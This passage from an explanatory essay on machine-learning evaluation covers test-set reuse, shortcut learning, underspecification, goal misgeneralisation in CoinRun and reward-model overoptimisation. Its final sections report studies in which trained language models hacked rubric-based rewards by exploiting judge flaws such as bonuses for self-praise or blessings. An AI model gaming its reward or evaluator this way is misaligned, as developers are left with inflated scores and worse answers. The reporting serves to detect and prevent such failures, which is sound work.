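2. If they differ by less than a threshold, it returns the training accuracy. With a threshold of 3 points, a detector that scores 91% in training and 90% on the withheld photographs gets the answer 91%.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the withheld accuracy plus a small random amount, and deducts one from a budget. A detector that scores 99% in training and 90% on the withheld photographs might get the answer 90.4%.
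4. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

The algorithm also adds random noise to the threshold, so no single withheld example has much influence on what the analyst sees. This property is called differential privacy. Dwork and colleagues prove that an analyst who sees only the algorithm's answers is very unlikely to find a model that substantially overfits the withheld data, even if the analyst uses all the earlier answers to choose each model.

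The amount of withheld data that the theorem requires grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions, but it also grows with the budget, and the constants are very large. Suppose an analyst has 1,000 questions and a budget of ten, and wants every answer to be within 5 points of the truth with 95% confidence. The theorem then requires about 70 million withheld items. Using a fresh sample for each question would take about 2,100 items per question, or 2.1 million in total. With this budget, the theorem requires less data than fresh samples only beyond about 30,000 questions. An analyst can run Thresholdout on much less data by setting the threshold and the noise by judgement, but then has no proof that the answers are accurate.

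### Evidence from image benchmarks and Kaggle

Studies of heavily reused test sets found much milder effects than the worst cases. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) examined CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled images that researchers had used to compare models for almost ten years. They repeated the original procedures for collecting and labelling images to create new test sets, with 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, then tested old and recent models on them.

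Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on the new CIFAR-10 test set and by 11 to 14 points on the new ImageNet set, but the ranking of the models hardly changed. Recent models generally lost less than early ones. On CIFAR-10, the best model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while one of the oldest methods fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. Each point gained on the old test set corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.1 points on the new ImageNet set. If researchers had been fitting their models to the old test images, recent models should have lost more, because they came after more rounds of tuning.

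Percentage points make recent models look more robust than they are, because a model near 100% accuracy has little room to lose or gain. Recht and colleagues also convert accuracies to positions on a normal curve, which suits a simple model in which images vary in difficulty and classifiers vary in skill. On that scale, the best and the oldest CIFAR-10 methods both fell by 0.45 standard deviations. On ImageNet, the best model fell by 0.36 and AlexNet, a network from 2012, fell by 0.31. Recent models therefore did not clearly gain an advantage on the new images, but there is little sign that years of tuning made their old scores less trustworthy than those of early models.

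Recht and colleagues think accuracy dropped because the new images were harder. When they built three versions of the new ImageNet set, average accuracy ranged from 12 points below the original to 2 points above it, depending on how often paid workers had agreed that each image belonged to its class. Accuracy is therefore sensitive to the choice of images, but this doesn't fully explain the drop. Workers agreed slightly more often for the hardest new set than for the original (73% against 71%), so by this measure the new set should have been no harder. Recht and colleagues also concede that reuse could have inflated every model's score by about the same amount, which their comparison would not detect.

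Kaggle contests allow a cleaner comparison because most divide their test items at random into public and private parts. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) analysed 120 contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions. The public and private scores were close in 33 of the 34 contests scored by accuracy, and the exception had a split that was not truly random. Among the best submissions, other large gaps appeared in a contest with only 90 public test items and in one whose test items, about 4,000 in total, came from the brain recordings of just seven people.

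There were traces of overfitting elsewhere. In most of the biggest contests, gaps between public and private scores were larger than chance would predict, most noticeably among the top tenth of submissions and least among each team's first submission. But the effects were typically below 1 percentage point, and the test for chance did not allow for the fact that many submissions were probably near-copies. *Kaggle Chronicles*, a review of 15 years of contests, likewise found in 2025 that public and private scores generally moved in parallel, with large gaps in some contests.

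These results are compatible with Murray and Onken's observation that contestants often fall many places in the final ranking. Roelofs and colleagues point out that when many contestants have almost the same score, a small random error can move them a long way in the ranking.

One possible reason the effect was so mild is that researchers who check only whether a new model clearly beats the previous best are, as Blum and Hardt suggest, in effect following the Ladder. Recht and colleagues add that standard training methods may produce only a narrow range of models, which leaves little scope for finding one that happens to suit the test set. The networks they tested on CIFAR-10 did share many errors, but Recht and colleagues found little evidence to favour either explanation.

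Roelofs and colleagues question whether limiting the reuse of test data makes results more reliable. They can't tell from their data, because Kaggle restricts how often contestants can submit. Overfitting was small in the contests, but these limits were in place and most contestants were trying to build good models rather than attack the leaderboard.

### Selective submission to language-model leaderboards

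Commercial developers have stronger reasons to select for a high score. Chatbot Arena asks visitors to compare two anonymous answers to a question of their own, then uses a statistical model to turn the votes into scores that rank the language models. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies could test many variants privately and publish only the best result. They counted 27 private variants from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google. They found none from academic laboratories.

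To see how much selection could matter, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, each with a margin of about 21 points either way, and four other models ranked between them. The difference is well within chance, so choosing the higher score is misleading. If the margins are 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical copies would gain about 21 points by luck.

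They also submitted two versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059 with nine models between them. Some of that gap may be a real difference in what voters prefer. Fresh votes after a model's release would separate the two explanations, provided the leaderboard discarded the votes used to choose the model. The simulations in *The Leaderboard Illusion* are less helpful because the reported gains are inconsistent, at about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 from twenty in another.

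Private testing also gives a company more of the Arena's questions to train on. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test set of similar questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The benefit for other tasks was limited. This suggests that a company can raise its ranking by adapting its model to the leaderboard without making the model much better in general.

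Several of the researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. Their main recommendations are to publish every score, including those of private variants, and to limit each company to perhaps three variants at a time. Publishing every score would not remove the effect of luck, but readers could count the variants and allow for it.

### Overfitting the evaluator

Developers can make the same mistake with a judge model, a language model that scores another model's outputs. Many now use one and adjust its instructions until its scores agree with human scores. The human scores then act as training data for the judge, so its agreement with them will overstate how well it matches human scores on new examples.

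Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a project in which a judge rated software code quality on a five-point scale. Wahi tuned the judge on 15 code directories until its ratings exactly matched the human engineers' on 12 of them (80%). With the same instructions, it matched their ratings on 28 (51.9%) of the full set of 54 directories, which included those 15. If the judge's ratings of the first 15 did not change, it agreed with the engineers on only 16 of the other 39 (41%).

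Overfitting may not explain the whole drop. Human engineers had rated only the 15 directories. The ratings for the other 39 came from another model that Wahi had tuned to match the engineers, so the judge may sometimes have been right where it disagreed with those ratings. The tuning set was also tiny, and Wahi elsewhere describes it as having ten cases. Even so, reporting the 80% as the judge's accuracy would have been badly misleading.

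The remedy is to withhold some human ratings when tuning the judge. Wahi's later system does something similar when it tunes instructions automatically. It fixes the split at the start and extracts only the overall pass rate on the withheld cases, not the individual failures. In the largest trial, the pass rate rose by 11.1 percentage points on 81 training cases and 10.5 points on 19 withheld ones. Wahi treats this as evidence of generalisation, but 10.5 points is only two cases out of 19, and repeating an unchanged test could change the result by one case. Most of the other withheld sets had four to eight cases, too few to reveal anything but a severe failure.

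## Checking for shortcuts that the withheld data share with the training data

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in the available data but not in general, such as the grass behind cows in photographs. Unlike an overfitted detail, a shortcut also raises the model's score on the withheld data. A developer can therefore withhold enough data, keep it out of training and use it only once, and still approve a model that relies on the wrong feature.

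"In general" should mean wherever people will use the model, so the developer only needs to know whether the feature will still predict the answer there. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) points out that if a correlation had to hold in every possible distribution, all correlations would count as spurious.

### Why a random split cannot expose a shortcut

Suppose half of a developer's photographs contain a cow. The background (grass or no grass) matches the label in 95% of the photographs. The presence of an animal's outline matches it in only 90%, because some cows are far away or partly out of view. A random split gives the withheld photographs about the same proportions, so a detector that uses the background scores about 95% on them and one that uses the outline scores about 90%. The developer therefore picks the background detector. On farms where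 background and label are unrelated, it is right 50% of the time, while the outline detector still scores 90%.

If the two features err independently, the difference on 1,000 photographs is already more than four standard errors, so a larger test set would only make the developer more confident in the wrong choice. Cross-validation has the same problem, because every fold contains the same mixture.

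Training has worked correctly, because always following the background is the most accurate rule for this collection. The background is right and the outline wrong in 9.5% of photographs (0.95 × 0.10), while the outline is right and the background wrong in 4.5% (0.05 × 0.90). When the two features disagree, the background is therefore right about two times in three.

The withheld data contain evidence against the background detector, but it is hard to see in the average accuracy. About 50 of the 1,000 withheld photographs have a background that doesn't match the label. The background detector gets all of these wrong, while the outline detector gets about 45 right. The developer can see this difference only if they recorded each photograph's background. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) describes the same pattern in real systems, where average accuracy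 can be high while accuracy on some subgroups is unacceptably low.

### X-ray classifiers that recognised the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks on chest X-rays. Their 158,323 X-rays came from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The labels showed pneumonia in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai, 1.2% from NIH and 1.0% from Indiana. They trained one network on X-rays from both Mount Sinai and NIH and measured its AUC, the share of positive-negative pairs that it ranked correctly.

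| Test | AUC |
|---|---|
| New patients from Mount Sinai and NIH, pooled | 0.931 |
| The Mount Sinai patients alone | 0.805 |
| The NIH patients alone | 0.733 |
| Patients from Indiana | 0.815 |
| Ranking the pooled patients by their hospital's pneumonia rate, without the X-rays | 0.861 |

The pooled score was misleading even for the two hospitals it came from. More than nine in ten X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and about four in five of the others came from NIH. In most pairs of one X-ray with pneumonia and one without, a network can therefore rank the one with pneumonia higher by recognising the hospital. This was easy, since another network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of X-rays from these two. The metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the image often has a style specific to the hospital, but most other parts of the image were also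 enough to identify NIH.

To test whether the unequal pneumonia rates caused the problem, Zech and colleagues drew new samples of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. With a rate of 5% at both hospitals, the AUC was 0.739 on withheld patients from those hospitals and 0.732 on patients in Indiana. Strengthening the shortcut by setting the rates to 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH raised the first AUC to 0.899 and lowered the second to 0.641. The Indiana data contained only 39 cases of pneumonia, so each AUC there is uncertain by almost 0.1 either way, but it is hard to explain why the two scores moved in opposite directions unless the model used the shortcut.

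DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, examined a more extreme case. Many developers of COVID-19 detectors had taken their positive X-rays from one source and their negative ones from another, so a detector could classify the X-rays by recognising their source. DeGrave and colleagues rebuilt such a detector and trained a second one on X-rays from a single region of Spain, where they expected fewer shortcuts. Both detectors had an AUC above 0.99 on withheld X-rays from their own sources. On each other's data, their AUCs fell to 0.76 and 0.70, so they lost roughly half of their advantage over guessing.

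They also edited individual X-rays. In one pair, a positive and a negative image, they swapped the markers that show the patient's left or right side. The detector's predicted odds of COVID-19 for the negative image rose from about one in a million to about even. Only about four of 1,000 random patches of the same size had a larger effect.

An external test can miss a shortcut that the new data share with the training data. DeGrave and colleagues found that patients' positioning differed between positive and negative X-rays in both of their data sets, so even the scores of 0.76 and 0.70 may partly reflect shortcuts. Zech and colleagues mention a shortcut that might work in every hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, and a network can learn to detect the tube instead of the collapsed lung. It would then miss untreated patients.

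Later work suggests that careful data collection helps. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each look for one kind of shortcut, such as image sharpness. If such a network can tell positive X-rays from negative ones, the data set contains that shortcut. The method found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a public collection from computer scientists, but none in three collections curated by medical professionals. Those three may still contain shortcuts that were not tested. Performance can also drop between data sets from a single institution. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, report that a COVID-19 classifier's AUC fell from 0.76 on its own data set to 0.67 on a second set from the same institution, although a drop alone does not prove that a shortcut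 was responsible. As the cow example suggests, adding data does not necessarily reduce the problem, and *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* gives the same warning.

### Models with equal scores that fail differently

A model can also learn a shortcut that predicts no better than the right feature. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models with about the same withheld score. But these models may behave differently on other data.

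Their simplest example is a forecast of an epidemic. At the start, infections grow at a rate of

$$\beta - \frac{1}{D}$$

where $\beta$ is the rate at which an infected person infects others and $D$ is the number of days they stay infectious. If $\beta$ is 0.3 and $D$ is 10, infections grow at 0.2 a day. They grow at the same rate if $\beta$ is 0.7 and $D$ is 2. Data from the first weeks fit both forecasts equally well, whichever days the analyst withholds. But in the standard model of an epidemic, the first pair of values leads to a peak with about 30% of the population infected at once, and the second to a peak of about 4.5%.

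D'Amour and colleagues then looked for the same problem in neural networks. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, 50 times on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training. Accuracy averaged 75.9% on ordinary withheld images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated copies, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The lower average shows that pixelated images are hard, and the wider spread shows that the training data did not determine how the network would handle them. Ordinary accuracy did not clearly predict which runs would do well on pixelated images. The spread was much smaller (0.2 points) on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in varied settings, so the size of the problem depends on the test.

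D'Amour and colleagues also trained 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, to work out which person a pronoun refers to. Accuracy ranged only from 96.0% to 96.5%. For each version, the researchers measured how much its answers depended on gender for different professions, and correlated this with the share of women in each profession. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, so some versions relied on gender stereotypes much more than others.

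One extra test may not be enough to pick the best of these models, because doing well on one unfamiliar test set is weak evidence of doing well on another. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) scored language models on several unfamiliar test sets during fine-tuning (further training on a particular task), then removed the part of each score that performance on familiar data could explain. Whether the remaining scores on two test sets rose together or moved in opposite directions depended strongly on the model.

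### The agent that ran past the coin

In reinforcement learning, a developer trains a program, called an agent, by rewarding some outcomes of its actions. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple video game for testing whether agents can handle new levels. The agent starts at the far left of each level, has to avoid obstacles, and earns its only reward by collecting a coin at the far right. A program generates the levels, so there are always more that the agent hasn't seen.

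If the coin is at the right-hand end of every level, testing an agent on unseen levels can't show whether it is heading for the coin or just heading right. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) separated the two by putting the coin in random places. The agent generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, still avoiding obstacles. They call this goal misgeneralisation, where an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but appears to pursue a different goal. They also tested whether the agent was heading for the wall behind the coin's usual place, by making the wall permeable. The agent ran through the wall all 114 times it got there, which supports the explanation that it was simply moving right.

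A follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), shows why such a test needs a baseline. A standard agent got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, because an agent often runs into the coin on its way. The small difference could come from the standard agent's greater skill at staying alive, so its score isn't clear evidence of partial success.

More varied training can remove the shortcut. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the result. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent that trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to collect them anywhere. Other shortcuts take more variation to remove. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues' agent learned to go to the corner that held a piece of cheese, and it kept relying on location until the cheese's position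 varied over quite a large area. The 2023 follow-up also reports an agent that generalised correctly, but only after it had continued to learn, without rewards, on levels with moved coins. This method requires the developer to already have examples of the new conditions.

### How to look for shortcuts

The cases suggest a procedure with four steps:

1. List the features that could stand in for the right one.
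2. Build test cases in which these features and the right one disagree.
3. Withhold a whole domain, such as a farm or a hospital.
4. Train the model with several random seeds and compare the runs on the new tests.

The list should start with how the data were put together. Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports that DeGrave and Janizek advise working with clinicians to identify such features. For the cow detector, a farmer might suggest grass, feeding troughs and the time of day. The developer can also train a second network to recognise which farm a photograph came from. If it succeeds, and cows are more common in the photographs from some farms, the farm is a possible shortcut. People miss such features. Zech and colleagues discovered that Mount Sinai's emergency department stored its X-rays with inverted colours only after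 inspecting images by hand.

Step 2 produces what D'Amour and colleagues call stress tests, evaluations on inputs chosen to reveal what a model relies on. For a single suspected shortcut, the developer needs four groups of photographs:

| Photographs | Number in 1,000 withheld at random | Number in a stress test of 1,000 | Background detector's accuracy | Outline detector's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
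| Cow on grass | 475 | 250 | 100% | 90% |
| Cow elsewhere | 25 | 250 | 0% | 90% |
| Grass without a cow | 25 | 250 | 0% | 90% |
| Neither | 475 | 250 | 100% | 90% |

The random sample already contains all four groups, but at 90% accuracy the standard error of a score is 6 percentage points with 25 photographs and 1.9 with 250. If new photographs are hard to get, the developer can edit old ones by pasting the same cow onto grass and onto concrete. Traces of the editing might change the model's answer, so the developer should also make irrelevant edits for comparison, as DeGrave and colleagues did with random patches.

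Withholding a domain can expose shortcuts that nobody listed, but only if they work differently there. For example, withholding a farm with green fields won't show whether a model relies on grass. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) tested detectors of AI-written text on the output of a language model that had not supplied their training examples. The detectors did better when the two models' writing overlapped more, with a correlation of 0.755. The developer should therefore withhold a domain that differs from the training data at least as much as the place of use does. Each domain also needs both positive and negative cases. Otherwise, a model trained on the pooled domains can use the domain to predict the label, as the COVID-19 detectors did.

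In step 4, the developer first checks that the runs have nearly equal ordinary scores, then compares the spread of their scores on the stress tests. If the full model is too expensive to retrain, the developer can vary only the fine-tuning, as D'Amour and colleagues did with two medical classifiers. Scores on small groups show some spread by chance. When D'Amour and colleagues compared accuracy across skin types in ten versions of a skin-disease classifier, sampling noise could explain the variation for three of the four types they tested.

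A wide spread is evidence of underspecification, but a narrow one does not rule out a shortcut. When the shortcut predicts better than the right feature, as in the 95% and 90% example, training favours the shortcut in every run. Langosco and colleagues saw the same wrong behaviour across several seeds.

### When ordinary accuracy predicts accuracy elsewhere

Despite these failures, an ordinary withheld score is very useful for choosing a model on many image tests. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller (not the Miller who wrote about error bars), Taori and colleagues (2021) evaluated more than 3,000 models on data like their training data and on data from elsewhere. They converted the accuracies to positions on a normal curve, as Recht and colleagues had done, and found that when one score was plotted against the other, the models usually lay close to a straight line. The table gives $R^2$, the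 share of the variation in the second score that the line accounts for.

| Training data | Shifted test | Models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Images of the same classes from another collection | 949 | 0.991 |
| ImageNet | The new test set of Recht and colleagues | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images | Later years, scored on the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs, models pre-trained on ImageNet | Cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 |
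| Wildlife photographs, models trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 63 | 0.536 |

On CIFAR-10 and several other data sets, changing a model's size, training time or amount of data only moved it along the line. So when the line holds, a developer can choose between models by their ordinary scores. But those scores don't measure how well the chosen model will do on other data, where accuracy can still fall a long way.

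This is compatible with the findings of D'Amour and colleagues, who compared models of equal accuracy, whereas Miller and colleagues compared weak models with strong ones. If accuracy on the shifted data has a standard deviation of 15 points across all models and 2.4 points among models with the same ordinary score, the line still has an $R^2$ of about 0.97. It is therefore useful for rejecting weak models but poor for choosing among the best few.

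The pattern can also fail to hold. In a task of spotting tumours in tissue images, Miller and colleagues found almost no linear relationship between models' accuracy at familiar hospitals and their accuracy at a new one. Among models with 95% accuracy at familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. The hospitals differ mainly in how they stain and photograph tissue. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the variation.

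*Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) uses images of handwritten digits whose colour usually indicates the label, and some of the labels are wrong. When models fitted all the labels exactly, including the wrong ones, those with higher ordinary accuracy did worse on data where colour was less informative. With clean labels, or when training stopped before the models fitted the wrong ones, models with higher ordinary accuracy also did better on that data, as is usual. The colour shortcut was therefore not enough by itself to reverse the ranking in this experiment.

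For language models, the evidence is mixed. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) found that a model's loss on familiar kinds of text predicted its loss on unfamiliar data, in this case computer code, better than measurements of its internal geometry did. This supports using ordinary scores, but only shows that they beat one alternative. By contrast, *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) reports that two models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B-Instruct, solved every artificial reasoning problem that had two steps, as in their training, but almost none with a different number of steps. A test on the familiar problems alone could not have distinguished a model with a general method from one without. These models are small by the standards of 2026, and the strongest current ones may do better.

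Developers can check whether scores on the ordinary test rise in line with scores in use for their own task. They can score a dozen existing models of varied quality on the ordinary test and on a few hundred cases from the setting where the model will be used, then plot one score against the other. If the points lie close to a rising line, the cheaper ordinary test is good enough for most comparisons. If they scatter, developers should choose between models by their scores on the new cases, and withhold some of those cases for a final test.

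## Checking a trained model against a second measure of the goal

A test on new farms or hospitals changes the cases but usually keeps the same scoring method, so it can't expose a mistake that the annotators make everywhere, such as overlooking cows lying down. To catch such a mistake, the developer needs a second measure that scores the same outputs against the same goal in a different way.

A second measure is most useful for judging a change to the model. Suppose the developer trains the cow detector for another week and tests it on the same 1,000 withheld photographs before and after. In 50 of these, the only cow is lying down, and the annotators labelled all 50 "no cow". Location collars provide a second measure by showing where the cows were.

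| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes on the other 950 photographs | 30 | 30 |
| Lying cows detected, out of 50 | 30 | 5 |
| Error against the labels | 6.0% | 3.5% |
| Error against the collars | 5.0% | 7.5% |

The extra week removed two fifths of the errors measured against the labels, but raised the error measured against the collars by half, because the detector learned only to repeat the annotators' mistake. Withholding more labelled photographs would not have revealed this.

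### Choosing the second measure

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959), by the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske, explains how to check why two measures agree. Two questionnaires may agree because they measure the same trait, or only because people tend to answer all questionnaires in a similar way. Campbell and Fiske therefore recommended measuring at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and comparing the correlations. Measures of the same trait by different methods should agree, and they should agree more closely than measures of different traits, even those that share a method.

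For example, suppose a judge model and a group of experts each score 500 chatbot answers for accuracy and for fluency, with these invented results:

| Scores compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Accuracy by the judge and accuracy by the experts | 0.45 |
| Fluency by the judge and fluency by the experts | 0.60 |
| Accuracy and fluency, both by the judge | 0.75 |
| Accuracy and fluency, both by the experts | 0.20 |
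| Accuracy by the judge and fluency by the experts | 0.40 |

The judge's accuracy scores correlate moderately with the experts' accuracy scores, but almost as well with the experts' fluency scores and much more strongly with the judge's own fluency scores. The judge seems to rate answers as more accurate when they read well. A chatbot trained on those scores would probably become more fluent without becoming much more accurate, and asking the same judge further questions would not reveal this. A second judge model might have the same bias, so experts who look up the facts are a better second measure.

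The second measure also has to be precise enough to detect the change. If experts mark 400 answers as right or wrong, the margin of error is up to 5 percentage points, so they could miss a gain or loss of 2 points. The second measure can cost far more per answer than the proxy, because the developer needs it for only a few hundred answers at a time. Training on it would turn it into another proxy, and a later section discusses when that is worthwhile.

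### Overoptimisation of a reward model

Chatbot developers can't write down a formula for a good answer, so they often ask people which of two answers they prefer and train a reward model to predict these preferences. They then adjust the chatbot so that its answers get high scores from the reward model. These scores are a proxy for answer quality, and developers overoptimise this proxy if they continue after the answers stop improving.

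Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this process. Human judgements at every stage would have been too expensive, so a large reward model took the place of the people:

1. They chose a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard. Its scores defined the goal within the experiment.
2. A language model wrote pairs of answers, and the gold model marked the better answer in each pair. This produced 100,000 comparisons, a tenth of which they withheld.
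3. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict the gold model's choices. These were the proxies.
4. They optimised the language model against one proxy at a time and scored the results with both the proxy and the gold model.

The experiments used two methods to optimise against the proxy. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the language model writes $n$ answers to a question and the answer with the highest proxy score is selected. Reinforcement learning uses the proxy's scores to adjust the language model's parameters.

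To measure the amount of optimisation, they used the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the starting model and the optimised one:

$$KL = E_{new}\left[\ln \frac{p_{new}(answer)}{p_{start}(answer)}\right]$$

This is zero if the two models give every answer the same probability, and grows as the new model concentrates on answers that the starting model rarely gave. For best-of-n sampling it equals $\ln n - (n-1)/n$. With $d = \sqrt{KL}$, the following curves fitted the gold scores well, taking the starting model's score as zero:

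$$R_{bon}(d) = d(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{RL}(d) = d(a - b \ln d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between methods and can change with the reward model. The constant $a$ determines how fast the gold score rises early on, and $b$ determines how strongly further optimisation lowers it.

The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = a/(2b)$ and returns to zero at $d = a/b$. With illustrative values of $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, the peak is at $d = 2$, which means choosing the best of about 147 answers. Gao and colleagues found no formula that fitted the proxy scores well, but the scores rose roughly in proportion to $d$. This example therefore assumes a proxy score of $1.2d$.

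| Answers to choose from | $d$ | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 1.63 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 2.40 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 2.92 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 3.80 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 4.00 | 4.80 | 0.00 |

A developer who can see only the proxy score has no reason to stop at any row of this table.

The reinforcement learning curve peaks where $\ln d = a/b - 1$. In an explanation of the mathematics behind these measurements, OpenAI reports that reinforcement learning could typically reach a divergence of about 10 before the true objective started to fall, in settings such as summarisation. That is a $d$ of 3.2, which implies that $a$ was a little more than twice $b$. Best-of-n sampling would need about 60,000 answers per question to reach the same divergence. The formula can't be right very close to $d = 0$, where its slope is infinite.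 Divergence is also a poor way to compare the two methods, because reinforcement learning moves the model much further for the same gain. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold scores directly against proxy scores, the methods looked more alike.

They also tested the best-of-n formula on new data. They chose it using results for up to 1,000 answers, then ran the experiment with up to 60,000 and found that the formula still predicted the gold score.

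### Why the gold score falls

In the table, the proxy score rises faster than the gold score from the beginning. Luck is enough to explain this. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. An answer with a very high proxy score is then partly good and partly lucky, and the share of a proxy gain that is real is on average

$$\frac{Var(gold)}{Var(gold) + Var(noise)}$$

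If the noise has a fifth of the gold score's variance, five sixths of each gain in the proxy score is real, which matches the initial slopes of 1.2 for the proxy score and 1 for the gold score. The same luck inflates the winning score when a developer picks the best of 100 detectors.

Noise of this kind makes the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy, but it can't make the gold score fall. Gao and colleagues think the gold score falls mainly because optimisation produces answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may learn to reward length without limit, even though a very long answer is worse than a moderately long one.

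This explanation fits their other results. Larger reward models had a smaller $b$. Training on more comparisons also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did hardly better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. A penalty on divergence had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early.

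There was weak evidence that reward models with the same loss on the withheld comparisons were equally robust to optimisation, whatever their size. But the comparisons were between answers the language model wrote before optimisation, so they could not directly test the reward model on the answers optimisation later produced.

The experiment is dated in some respects because it used GPT-3 models, which Gao and colleagues did not think capable of deliberately manipulating the proxy. Such manipulation might follow a different curve. The gold model was also similar to the proxies, and reward models often make the same kinds of mistakes, so a proxy may diverge from real human preferences sooner than from another reward model. Even a reward model that matched its human labellers perfectly would reward answers that only looked good to them.

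### Rubric-scoring judges in 2026

More recent training methods often use a rubric, which is a list of criteria written for each question. One criterion might be "mentions that the drug causes drowsiness". A judge model checks which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. Using a rubric makes the proxy easier to inspect, but the proxy still diverges from the goal in the same way.

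Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, reproduced reward hacking by planting a flaw in the reward. One judge scored each answer against the rubric, and a second judge added a bonus of 0.5 if the answer contained a particular feature: certain words, a blessing, self-praise, or a certain format. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the sum and tracked the rubric score separately. In six of eight combinations of feature and data set, the sum kept rising while the rubric score levelled off or fell. In the other two, the model never learned to get the bonus.

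The model began exploiting some of the judge's flaws much sooner than others. On medical questions, it began exploiting the bonus for blessings at about step 68 of training and the bonus for self-praise at about step 460. The flaws it exploited early tended to reward features that already appeared as often in good answers as in bad ones, so ordinary improvement didn't suppress those features. Looking for absurd answers is therefore an unreliable way to check a judge, because the most natural-looking flaws can take hold first.

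Scores on two other tests show how much the bonuses worsened the model's answers. HealthBench grades medical answers using rubrics, and Arena-Hard uses a language model to compare answers to general questions.

| Training on medical questions | HealthBench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.8 | 10.3 |
| Rubric score only | 47.4 | 10.6 |
| With a bonus for certain words | 44.4 | 10.5 |
| With a bonus for blessings | 43.2 | 10.7 |
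| With a bonus for self-praise | 36.1 | 8.5 |

The bonus for blessings removed nearly all the improvement the model could have made on HealthBench, but did not lower its Arena-Hard score. On a separate data set about following instructions, the bonus for self-praise lowered the score on an instruction-following test from 31.7 to 23.7, while the Arena-Hard score rose slightly. Wang and colleagues suspect that Arena-Hard's evaluator gives higher scores for the same features that the bonuses rewarded. A developer who used Arena-Hard as the second measure would have missed most of this damage.

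Planted flaws make the cause clear, but they may be easier to exploit than natural ones. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary judge models in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a language model on medical and scientific questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Their second measure was a panel of three leading models from different companies, which applied the same rubrics to the same answers.

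At each checkpoint, the researchers calculated the share of criteria newly counted as met by the training judge that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Results on HealthBench, which was not used in training, were similar. The model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the end. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak judge about as much as the original 7-billion-parameter model did.

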